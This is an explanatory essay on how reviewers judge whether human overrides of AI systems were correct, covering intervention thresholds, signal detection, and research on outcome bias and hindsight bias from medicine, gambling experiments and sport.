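# Outcome bias in judging whether human overrides of AI were correct

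## What makes an override correct

An override occurs when a person stops, corrects or decides against an AI system's action or recommendation. For example, the safety driver of a self-driving car brakes and takes the wheel, which ends automated driving and is known to engineers as a disengagement. A radiologist finds a bleed on a head scan that an AI tool rated as probably clear, and changes the report. A judge releases a defendant whom a risk-assessment program rated as likely to reoffend. A supervisor halts a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, when it is about to delete a folder.

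The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse a software agent's actions, and for the agent to be unable to tamper with the controls. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use the broader term "intervention", which also includes flagging a case or retraining the model.

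A person who can override an AI still has to decide when to do so. A supervisor, a review board or sometimes a court later judges whether the person decided rightly, and by then everyone knows the outcome. People tend to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on its result, which is called outcome bias. But much of the difficulty starts earlier, with deciding what "correct" means.

### Justified, needed, successful

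A *justified* override was the better choice given what the person knew or should have known at the time. A *needed* override is one without which the AI would in fact have caused harm. A *successful* override is one after which the harm did not occur. These are separate properties, and all eight combinations can happen. Take a self-driving car coming up to a crossing, where the feared harm is hitting a pedestrian:

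| Justified | Needed | Successful | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A pedestrian steps out and the car keeps its speed. The driver brakes and stops short. The software had not detected the pedestrian. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The same, but there is ice that nobody could have seen, and the car slides into the pedestrian. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The same view from the driver's seat, but the software had detected the pedestrian and would have braked a moment later. |
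| Yes | No | No | The driver steers left to clear the pedestrian, who jumps the same way. The software would have stopped in time. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The driver, looking at a phone, hits the brake by accident. The software had missed a pedestrian whom the driver never saw. |
| No | Yes | No | The same accident with the pedal, but too light to stop the car. |
| No | No | Yes | The driver takes over on an empty road out of boredom. Nobody gets hurt. |
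| No | No | No | The bored driver takes over, drifts, and hits a pedestrian whom the software would have avoided. |

In the first and third rows, the driver sees the same thing and does the same thing. The only difference is inside the software, which the driver cannot see, so if one override was justified, the other was too. The fifth row shows the reverse case, a careless act that happened to save a life. It was still careless, and a driver who kept acting that way would sooner or later cause the outcome in the last row.

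Success is the easiest of the three properties to observe but the least informative, since half the rows have it, including the one with the bored driver on the empty road. Need is harder to observe because the override usually stops the AI before anyone can see what it would have done.

Much of the research on how people use AI advice judges an override by whether it was needed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call an override correct if the AI's recommendation was wrong, and wrong if the recommendation was right. In their example, an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right. A person who overrides all ten makes three correct overrides and seven wrong ones, and ends up with 30% accuracy instead of 70%. This definition works well for scoring many decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed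 22 experiments and found that the usual definition of appropriate reliance on AI still depends on whether the advice was correct.

Fok and Weld (2023) show in *In Search of Verifiability* why the usual definition is a poor way to judge a single choice. In their example, two loan applications have identical features, and the AI rates both applicants as unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer was right to follow the AI in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing distinguished the applications when the officer made the decisions. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which the person should follow whichever party, human or AI, can be expected to do better.

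Fok and Weld's rule is to rely on the party most likely to have the right answer. This is close to "justified", but it is good advice only when the possible mistakes are about equally bad. A driver may think it 98% likely that the car will cope and still be right to brake, because a crash would be much worse than braking unnecessarily.

### The intervention threshold

Suppose that the AI, left alone, will cause harm of size H with probability p, and that intervening costs C and always prevents the harm. Leaving the AI alone costs pH on average. Intervening costs C whatever happens. So intervening is the better choice when pH is greater than C, which is to say when

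p > C/H.

The ratio C/H is the intervention threshold: the probability of harm above which intervening costs less, on average, than leaving the AI alone.

Suppose the harm, H, is 1,000 and the loss from stopping the AI, C, is 5, in the same unit. Stopping is then right when the chance of harm is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If a person stops the AI 100 times when the chance of harm is 2%, the total loss is 500. Letting it run all 100 times would cause harm twice on average, for a loss of 2,000. Stopping is right every time, even though about 98 of the 100 stops will turn out to be unneeded.

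Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. According to the formula in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H, in this formula only, is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With the numbers above, the benefit is 995 (the loss of 1,000 avoided, minus 5) and the harm is 5, so the threshold is 1/200, the same 0.5%.

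Pauker and Kassirer also gave the doctor a third option, running a test first, and derived a separate threshold for it. Overseers of AI can often do something similar, such as pausing an agent to read its log. Pausing is less disruptive than killing the job, so it makes sense at a lower probability of harm.

Rules of thumb for software agents apply the same logic informally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. Approval takes a few seconds of someone's attention, so C is small, while H can be very large if the mistake is irreversible. The *Singapore Consensus* makes the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for setting thresholds. That seems sensible, because an operator in the middle of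 a shift is badly placed to decide how heavily to weigh a harm.

So far the intervention has been safe and fully effective. Often it is neither. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a drug that prevents blood clots can cause bleeding. Let the intervention prevent the harm only in a fraction e of the cases where the AI would have caused it, and let it bring a harm K of its own with probability q. The condition becomes

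p > (C + qK)/(eH).

If H stays at 1,000 and C at 5, but the intervention has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad accident, the threshold triples to 1.5%, and stopping at 2% is still right. If the intervention also works only half the time, the threshold rises to 3%, and stopping at 2% is a mistake. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a similar formula for drugs, in which the harm of treatment is divided by the drug's efficacy times the harm of the disease. They add a weight for the patient's values, so a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot has twice the threshold.

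Overriding an AI can have large side effects. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a second AI model, a critic, watched software agents at work and intervened when it predicted failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Intervention rescued a fraction r of the runs that would have failed, and caused a fraction d of the runs that would have succeeded to fail. If a fraction p of runs would fail without intervention, intervening gains pr and loses (1 − p)d, so it raises the success rate only when p exceeds d/(r + d). For one agent in a simulated household, pilot runs gave an r of about 12% and a d of about 56%, which put the threshold at about 82%. That agent failed 89% of the time, so intervention should have helped slightly. On the full set of tasks, the best method raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Another agent, which had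 been succeeding 64% of the time on a question-answering test, fell below 39% under every version of the intervention, although the critic was very good at telling failing runs from sound ones. The overseer in these experiments was a program, and a person might interrupt less disruptively, but the same formula would apply.

### Why a low threshold means many false alarms

Signal detection theory, which describes how people or instruments pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes four cases. Overriding an AI that would have caused harm is a *hit*, and leaving it alone is a *miss*. Overriding an AI that would have done no harm is a *false alarm*, and leaving it alone is a *correct rejection*. "Hit" and "false alarm" therefore describe whether an override was needed, not whether the person chose well. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies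 the theory to overseers who look for unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones.

Imagine 10,000 situations. In 9,000 of them the chance of harm is 0.1%, and in the other 1,000 it is 2%. A person with a 0.5% threshold, who reads these chances perfectly, overrides the second group and leaves the first alone. On average:

| | AI would have caused harm | AI would have done no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Person overrides | 20 hits | 980 false alarms |
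| Person leaves the AI alone | 9 misses | 8,991 correct rejections |

At the earlier costs, the overrides come to 5,000 and the misses to 9,000, for a total of 14,000. Never overriding would cost 29,000, and always overriding 50,000. A manager who saw only that 98% of the overrides were unneeded might tell the person to stop overriding, which would roughly double the losses. The person can't avoid unneeded overrides by being more careful, because a threshold of 0.5% means acting on cases where harm is very unlikely, and most of those cases will turn out harmless. Better information could separate the 20 needed overrides from the 980 unneeded ones, but this person doesn't have it.

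False alarms can also come from poor judgement. Signal detection theory tells the two causes apart by separating *sensitivity* (how well the person distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones) from the *criterion* (how much evidence the person demands before acting). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the standard formulas. Sensitivity is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and the criterion is −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer therefore needs both rates. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome, so no false-alarm rate is too high in itself.

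Whether an overseer is worth having depends heavily on how bad each kind of error is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used language models as overseers, gives an example in which the overseer rejected 99% of wrong recommendations but also 58% of correct ones. If rejecting a correct recommendation is as bad as accepting a wrong one, such an overseer is worth having only when more than about 37% of recommendations are wrong. With the figures used above, 5 for rejecting a correct recommendation and 1,000 for accepting a wrong one, the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

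### Whose information counts

All of this takes p as given, but p depends on who estimates it. The definition of a justified override includes the phrase "knew or should have known", and both parts matter.

A nurse rejects an AI's proposed dose because the patient has just mentioned a kidney problem that is missing from the record. A competent colleague who had not heard the conversation would have accepted the dose, but the nurse's override is justified because what the person actually knew counts, even if nobody else knew it. A driver who seizes the wheel after misreading a dashboard light that the training covered is not justified. The override made sense given the driver's belief that the danger was high, but a competent driver would have known that the light did not indicate danger. The second half of the definition keeps this kind of ignorance from justifying an override. American negligence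 law has a similar structure. Judge Learned Hand's formula weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss, and the courts ask what a reasonable person would have done.

There are also limits to what a competent person "should have known." According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it properly. If the warning was in a log that the operator couldn't access, it should be considered in a review of the system's design rather than in judging the operator. It makes sense to compare the operator with a competent colleague on noticing and interpreting. Relevant knowledge includes the AI's record as well as the current situation. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers override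 it there.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter standard, which compares the person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information and uses it perfectly. This is useful in experiments because it marks the best result anyone could have reached, but it is too strict for judging blame when somebody had two seconds at a crossing. Competent people also share weaknesses. In Benk and Miller's experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes, although their overall accuracy was no different, and participants who knew more about the task were just as prone to this shift. The finding comes from word puzzles and may not apply in a hospital, but if it does, a competent colleague at the same screen would have leaned the same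 way.

Guo and colleagues also suggest measuring a mistake by its expected loss, which reviewers could do too. With the threshold at 0.5%, overriding at a 0.4% chance of harm is technically unjustified, but the expected loss is 1 unit, compared with 495 for leaving the AI alone at a 50% chance. Small errors in estimating p therefore matter little near the threshold, but a reviewer who already knows that the pedestrian died is liable to make a large error, which does matter, because a known result tends to look more predictable than it was (hindsight bias).

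## Outcome bias: judging the choice by its result

Outcome bias, strictly defined, is the effect of a result on the verdict when the decision and the information behind it stay the same. A reviewer who estimates the chance of harm perfectly can still judge the driver at the crossing more harshly because the pedestrian died. Hindsight bias, by contrast, distorts the estimate itself. A single review can show both biases. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch asked people to look back on the 2012 London Olympics and found that the two effects were independent.

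The condition about information is the hardest part of this definition to meet. People who take results into account are not necessarily biased, because a result may be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) therefore distinguished actor information, which only the decision-maker has, from judge information, which only the evaluator has, and joint information, which they share. The result is judge information. A clean test leaves no actor information, because the evaluator learns everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, as well as the result. The result then can't reveal anything about the quality of the decision, so any difference in ratings between good and bad results is bias.

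### Surgery, gambles and decks of cards

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments on this plan. In the first, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. The best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

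The death rate was 8% in both versions and only the ending differed, so the ratings should have been the same. Instead, they averaged 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death. A lower rating for the fatal version would have been reasonable if that version had mentioned a higher risk.

In another case, a physician had to choose between two diagnostic tests before operating. Baron and Hershey set the tests' accuracy figures so that either one would lead to a successful treatment about 59% of the time, so the correct rating was 0. Participants gave ratings close to 0 when the operation succeeded (−0.07 in one version, −0.22 in another) and about −1.3 when it failed.

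Across all matched pairs, the average gap was 0.70 points. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether the result should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not let it count, yet all four had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. Eight people is a very small sample, but it suggests that a reviewer's sincere assurance of having ignored the result is weak evidence that they did.

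The second experiment, with 41 participants and a scale from −30 to 30, found gaps of 4 to 5 points for surgery. Baron and Hershey suspected that the gaps arose because a death draws attention to existing arguments against operating, so they asked participants how important each argument was. When a physician had chosen surgery, the result shifted the importance ratings as predicted. When the patient had chosen, or when the decision was about a test, the result did not shift the ratings but outcome bias still appeared, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

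One of the cases about testing resembles an overseer's choice of whether to check before acting. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is 20% or more. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance of cancer to only about 17%, which is too low to justify treatment, so skipping the X-ray was right. Participants rated skipping it at −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and at −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer.

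The third experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the person choosing has no hidden information. In the medical vignettes, participants may have allowed for the fact that real physicians know more about their patients than a vignette reveals. In one bet, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The average gap over all such bets was 9.9 points, about twice the gap for surgery. If suspicions about hidden information had caused the effect, the gap should have been smaller for roulette than for surgery.

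The gambles also showed that the result of the option *not* taken can bias people. When the man took the sure $200, participants learned what the gamble would have paid. They rated his choice at 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won. The gap averaged 5 points across all the bets. An override resembles taking the $200 because the person accepts a modest, known drawback to avoid a risk. Reviewers of surgery rarely find out what would have happened otherwise, as Baron and Hershey point out, but reviewers of an override sometimes can, for example by running a simulation. If they learn that the car would have stopped by itself, which the driver did not know, this can distort their judgement in the same way.

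"Bad decision" can also mean "decision that turned out badly", and participants might have understood the question that way. In the fourth experiment, 29 people therefore also predicted how competent the physician would be in future. They knew that other hospital staff performed the operations, so surgical skill was irrelevant. Baron and Hershey counted each kind of rating only from people who said that results should not affect it. Ratings still differed between good and bad outcomes, by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale for the decision and 3.4 for competence. These effects are modest, and in 62% of pairs the participant gave the same competence rating after either outcome. Some of those who thought that results should count treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions."

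In the last experiment, 111 students each saw only one ending. They imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one condition, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. When participants read that both draws won, 13 became more willing to let this student choose for them again and one became less willing. When they read that both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing student had made the better choice, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones, which is a reason to switch, while a red card is a reason to stay. Participants therefore tended to prefer that the worse decision-maker choose for them. An organisation could make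 the same mistake when deciding which operator to keep at the controls.

### Larger samples and a changed death rate

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants, having registered their analysis plan beforehand. Each participant saw one version only, and had to answer questions about the scenario correctly, including one about the death rate, before rating it. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the case in a survey of 2,058 Americans and put it to the same people again about four weeks later. All three studies used a scale from −3 to 3:

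| Study | Who decided | Death rate stated in the success version | Death rate stated in the failure version | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 8% | 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 8% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 8% | 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 8% | 8% | 1.76 | 0.90 |
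| Toubia and colleagues, first wave | Physician | 8% | 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Toubia and colleagues, fourth wave | Physician | 8% | 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 |

Aiyer and colleagues found gaps of 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988. They advise caution about the comparison because the 1988 participants saw both versions and could copy their answers from one to the other. Still, the newer study was a clean test with a large sample, and it found a large bias.

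The *Twin-2K-500* result is harder to interpret because the death rate was 8% in the success version and only 2% in the failure version. The two groups therefore rated different decisions, so this isn't strictly a test of outcome bias as defined above. But operating at a 2% risk is a better decision than operating at an 8% risk, so unbiased participants should have rated the version in which the patient died higher. Participants in the first wave rated it 0.78 points lower. The direction of the effect is therefore very well supported, but its size is uncertain. The gap would presumably have been wider with equal death rates, though perhaps not by much, since each participant saw only one of the figures and may have thought of either as "a small risk".

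Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer in place of each participant, based on that person's other answers. These simulated participants all approved of the operation, with no significant difference between the versions. This is weak evidence that an AI reviewer is free of outcome bias, because approval was so uniform that a difference could hardly have shown up, and the model is small and old by current standards.

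Studies have found different opinions about whether results *should* count. The Pennsylvania students mostly said no. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people said that results should not count. Those 44 also showed the bias, with mean ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Some participants may have been thinking of *possible* outcomes, which a physician should consider, and others may have been defending the rating they had just given. But if most participants did believe that actual results should count, many people on review boards will not regard judging by results as a mistake.

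When the operation had succeeded, participants in that study were also somewhat more inclined to think that most people would have made the same choice (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). The difference is small and the analysis was exploratory. The difference matters here because the test for a justified override refers to what a competent colleague would have known, and a reviewer can't escape the influence of the result merely by asking what a colleague would have done.

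### Physicians and coaches

Students and online workers have no practice in judging medical care. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. Each read four cases describing a patient and the care given, and learned at random that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the result. The cases ranged from excellent care to poor care by design. In three of them, the share of doctors who called the care adequate depended heavily on the ending:

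| Case | Intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the remaining case, a headache with excellent care, the ending made no significant difference.

The group without an outcome is a useful addition, because neither Baron and Hershey's experiments nor the replication by Aiyer and colleagues had one. It shows which outcome shifted judgments in each case. In the abdominal pain case, where the care was good, a good outcome barely changed approval, but a bad one nearly halved it. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, a good outcome tripled approval, but approval was already so low that a bad one could reduce it only slightly. If the same holds for overrides, a bad result will make some justified overrides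 look like mistakes, and an uneventful result will hide some careless ones.

These figures reflect hindsight bias as well as outcome bias. The doctors had to estimate the risk themselves, and in the same three cases, those who had read of a bad outcome gave the highest estimates. Plaum and colleagues found no sign that years of experience affected the ratings.

Studies of sport show outcome bias in decisions with real consequences. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Teams usually play about as well in both cases, so the ratings should be about the same, but coaches rated players sharply lower after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found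 that basketball coaches revised their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even if the loss was narrow, expected or due to something outside the team's control. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, found that luck had a significant effect on whether European football clubs dismissed their managers. They measured luck by injuries to the opposing team's players, for which a manager deserves neither credit nor blame.

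Ferguson also found that the bias was stronger in ratings that drew on less complete objective measures of performance, which is relevant to judging overrides. With less information, the coaches relied more on the score, which is reasonable up to a point.

### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

The main defence of judging a decision by its result is that the result is evidence of how good the decision was. This assumes that the reviewer cannot see everything the person knew or how they reasoned, and that good judgement makes good results more likely. If both assumptions hold, a bad result should lower the reviewer's opinion of the decision at least a little.

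Baron and Hershey accepted in 1988 that someone who knows nothing about a space-shuttle accident except that it happened can reasonably suspect bad decisions. They returned to the question in *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?* (Hershey and Baron, 1992). According to Lipshitz's reply, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), they criticised research in the field for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because careless decisions end badly, a decision that ended badly was careless. The argument fails in that form because careful decisions sometimes end badly too. Bayes' theorem makes it sound by taking into account how common careless decisions are and how often each kind ends badly.

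Suppose that 70% of operators are careful, that careful overrides go wrong 10% of the time, and that careless ones go wrong 30% of the time. Careful and careless operators override equally often. Out of 1,000 overrides, 700 are careful, of which 70 go wrong, and 300 are careless, of which 90 go wrong. So when a reviewer knows only that an override went wrong, the chance that the operator was careful is

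70/(70 + 90) ≈ 44%.

One bad result has lowered the chance that the override was careful from 70% to 44%. That large change is justified, but it is far from proof of carelessness. An organisation that disciplined the operator after every bad result would be punishing a careful person 44% of the time. A good result is less informative. Of the 840 overrides that went well, 630 were careful, so the chance rises only from 70% to 75%. An organisation that reviews only bad results will also miss most of the carelessness, because 210 of the 300 careless overrides went well.

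The result of an override is evidence of whether the operator was careful only to the extent that careful and careless operators get that result at different rates. Suppose careful operators step in when the chance of harm is 2%, and careless ones when it is 0.1%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 situations. If a simulation then shows that the AI would have done no harm, that is very weak evidence of carelessness, because the same is true of 98% of careful overrides and 99.9% of careless ones. If the chance that the operator was careful started at 70%, it would fall only to 69.6%. Finding that the AI would have done harm is much stronger evidence of care, because this is 20 times as likely for a careful override as for a careless one. It would raise the chance from 70% to about 98%.

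The defence weakens as the record of the decision improves. Suppose that the reviewer also has a log showing whether the operator was watching the screen and responding to a real warning. Careful operators pass this check more often than careless ones, and passing it doesn't otherwise affect the result. The chance that an operator who passed was careful is then as follows:

| Record of the decision | Before the result is known | After a bad result | Change |
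|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 44% | −26 points |
| Rough log (90% of careful and 30% of careless operators pass) | 87.5% | 70% | −17.5 points |
| Detailed log (95% of careful and 5% of careless operators pass) | 98% | 94% | −4 points |
| Complete record (only careful operators pass) | 100% | 100% | None |

With a complete record, the reviewer can see whether the override was justified, and the result adds no further evidence. The same is true if the record shows carelessness. A driver who wasn't paying attention was careless even if no accident followed. Baron and Hershey's participants had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, so they should not have adjusted their judgments for the outcome. They did so anyway, which suggests that people carry a useful habit over into cases where it no longer applies. This is the explanation Baron and Hershey favour.

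Real reviews fall somewhere in the middle rows. The nurse who heard a patient mention a kidney problem had information that no log contained, and the reviewer may have only the nurse's word for it. People who expect blame have a reason to improve their account, and Baron and Hershey note that judging by results is most defensible when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. When an operator's flattering recollection conflicts with a bad result, the result may well be the better evidence. This is a reason to record what the operator saw and did at the time, since a better record reduces the need to rely on the result.

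Courts face the same choice. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that lawyers have concentrated on keeping outcomes from jurors and have neglected their value as proof. Under Rule 403, American judges may exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs that value. In Wittlin's view, courts have had no systematic way to decide how much weight an outcome deserves and whether a jury should hear of it, so Wittlin proposes a framework for both decisions. Based on the Bayesian table, such a framework would probably give an override's outcome some weight when it is unclear what information the operator had, and very little when the logs show it.

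An organisation can also learn from a result without holding it against the person who made the decision. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of unknown composition, where each card is evidence about the rest. If a driver brakes hard for a possible pedestrian and the car behind hits the vehicle, the collision is evidence that hard braking on that road is riskier than anyone had assumed, and it should raise the threshold for braking there in future. But the driver had no way of knowing this, so the collision doesn't show that the decision to brake was wrong.

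### Moral luck

Some philosophers would object to keeping results out of the verdict. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term *moral luck* for cases in which something beyond a person's control affects how others judge that person morally. In Nagel's example, a truck driver has neglected to have the brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time and kills the child, most people blame the driver far more than an equally negligent driver who hits no one. On one view, this difference in blame is simply outcome bias. On another, people are answerable for what they cause, so the driver who killed a child has more to answer for.

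Both views are compatible with the definition of a justified override, because the disagreement is about blame. Whether a careless driver should have braked is a separate question from how severely to punish the driver, and results may properly influence the punishment. Baron and Hershey allow that punishing worse consequences more heavily can make sense even without appealing to moral luck, since it is usually hard to establish what someone knew and a simple rule sets a clear precedent for others. A review board could therefore consider the harm when choosing a penalty for an unjustified override, provided it had not used the harm to decide that the override was unjustified.

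## Hindsight bias: overrating what could have been foreseen

Even a reviewer who doesn't let the harm itself affect the verdict must estimate how likely the harm was. An override is justified only if that probability, as it looked at the time, was above the intervention threshold. Hindsight bias distorts the estimate because a known result seems to have been easier to predict than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 thinks Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%.

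Hindsight bias and outcome bias usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A reviewer can show hindsight bias without outcome bias, for example. Suppose a safety driver brakes when the chance of hitting a pedestrian is 2%, and the threshold for braking is 0.5%. A simulation later shows that the car would have hit someone, and the reviewer now puts the earlier chance at 10%. That estimate is five times too high, but the reviewer still correctly judges that braking was right, because both figures are above the threshold.

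Suppose a hospital protocol puts the risk of interrupting an automated infusion pump at 1%, and a nurse interrupts the pump because the dose looks wrong. A reviewer accepts the 1% figure whatever happens next, but calls the decision sound if the patient recovers and reckless if the patient is harmed. The reviewer is showing outcome bias without hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey's bypass case also separated the two biases, because they told participants the death rate. Recording a risk figure in advance therefore helps against hindsight bias but not outcome bias.

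Most reviewers have no such figure and must estimate the risk themselves, as the Dutch doctors tested by Plaum and colleagues did. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who read no ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9% on average, and those who read a bad ending put it at 32.4%. In the chest pain case, the average estimate was 49.2% with no ending, 62.2% after a bad ending and 38.2% after a good one. If good practice required another test whenever the risk exceeded 20%, typical doctors in the two abdominal pain groups could apply that rule correctly to their own estimates and still reach opposite verdicts. The doctor who read no ending would excuse a colleague who skipped the test, and the doctor who read the bad ending would find a breach.

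### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The page listed four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the ending. Each of four other groups read one more sentence, which presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. For three of those groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage. In one run of the war story, with 20 students per group, they gave these average figures:

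| Outcome | Probability given by students who read no ending | Probability given by students who read that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171%, although only one of the outcomes could occur and everyone had read the same account of the war. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled, and they shifted most for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. Doubling the odds would turn a 0.3% chance of harm into about 0.6%, enough to cross a 0.5% threshold. But every outcome in the experiment started above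 6%, so we can only guess how much the odds would shift for rarer harms.

Some of this could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff concedes that news of a Gurkha victory might rightly teach someone how much the extremes of heat and cold had mattered to the British. So in a second experiment, 80 students were asked to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had. In a third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. Learning about the war can't excuse these errors, because the task was to describe an uninformed person's view. A reviewer faces much the same task when asking what a competent colleague would have thought before the accident.

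Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues (2021), who tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its topic and reported result match the Brazilian study so closely that it may describe the same data. The size of the effect in this design is therefore uncertain. The case for hindsight bias in general doesn't depend on this experiment, since Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on the bias, covering subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes.

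### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three parts. *Memory distortion* is misremembering one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"). *Inevitability* is the belief that the event had to happen. *Foreseeability* is the belief that one knew, or would have known, that it was coming. They consider the evidence for separating the three still sparse, but the division is useful for reviews of overrides because each part distorts a different piece of evidence.

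Memory distortion affects the operator's own statement. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated how likely various events were before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had occurred. A driver who felt slightly uneasy before a crash may likewise remember being sure that something was wrong, and the reviewer may then ask why the driver waited so long to brake.

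An accident can seem inevitable in hindsight, and people then easily come to believe that it was foreseeable. For example, when a car slides into a pedestrian on ice that nobody could have seen, investigators who later learn the temperature, the speed and the state of the road can see that the slide was physically inevitable, but the driver could not have foreseen it.

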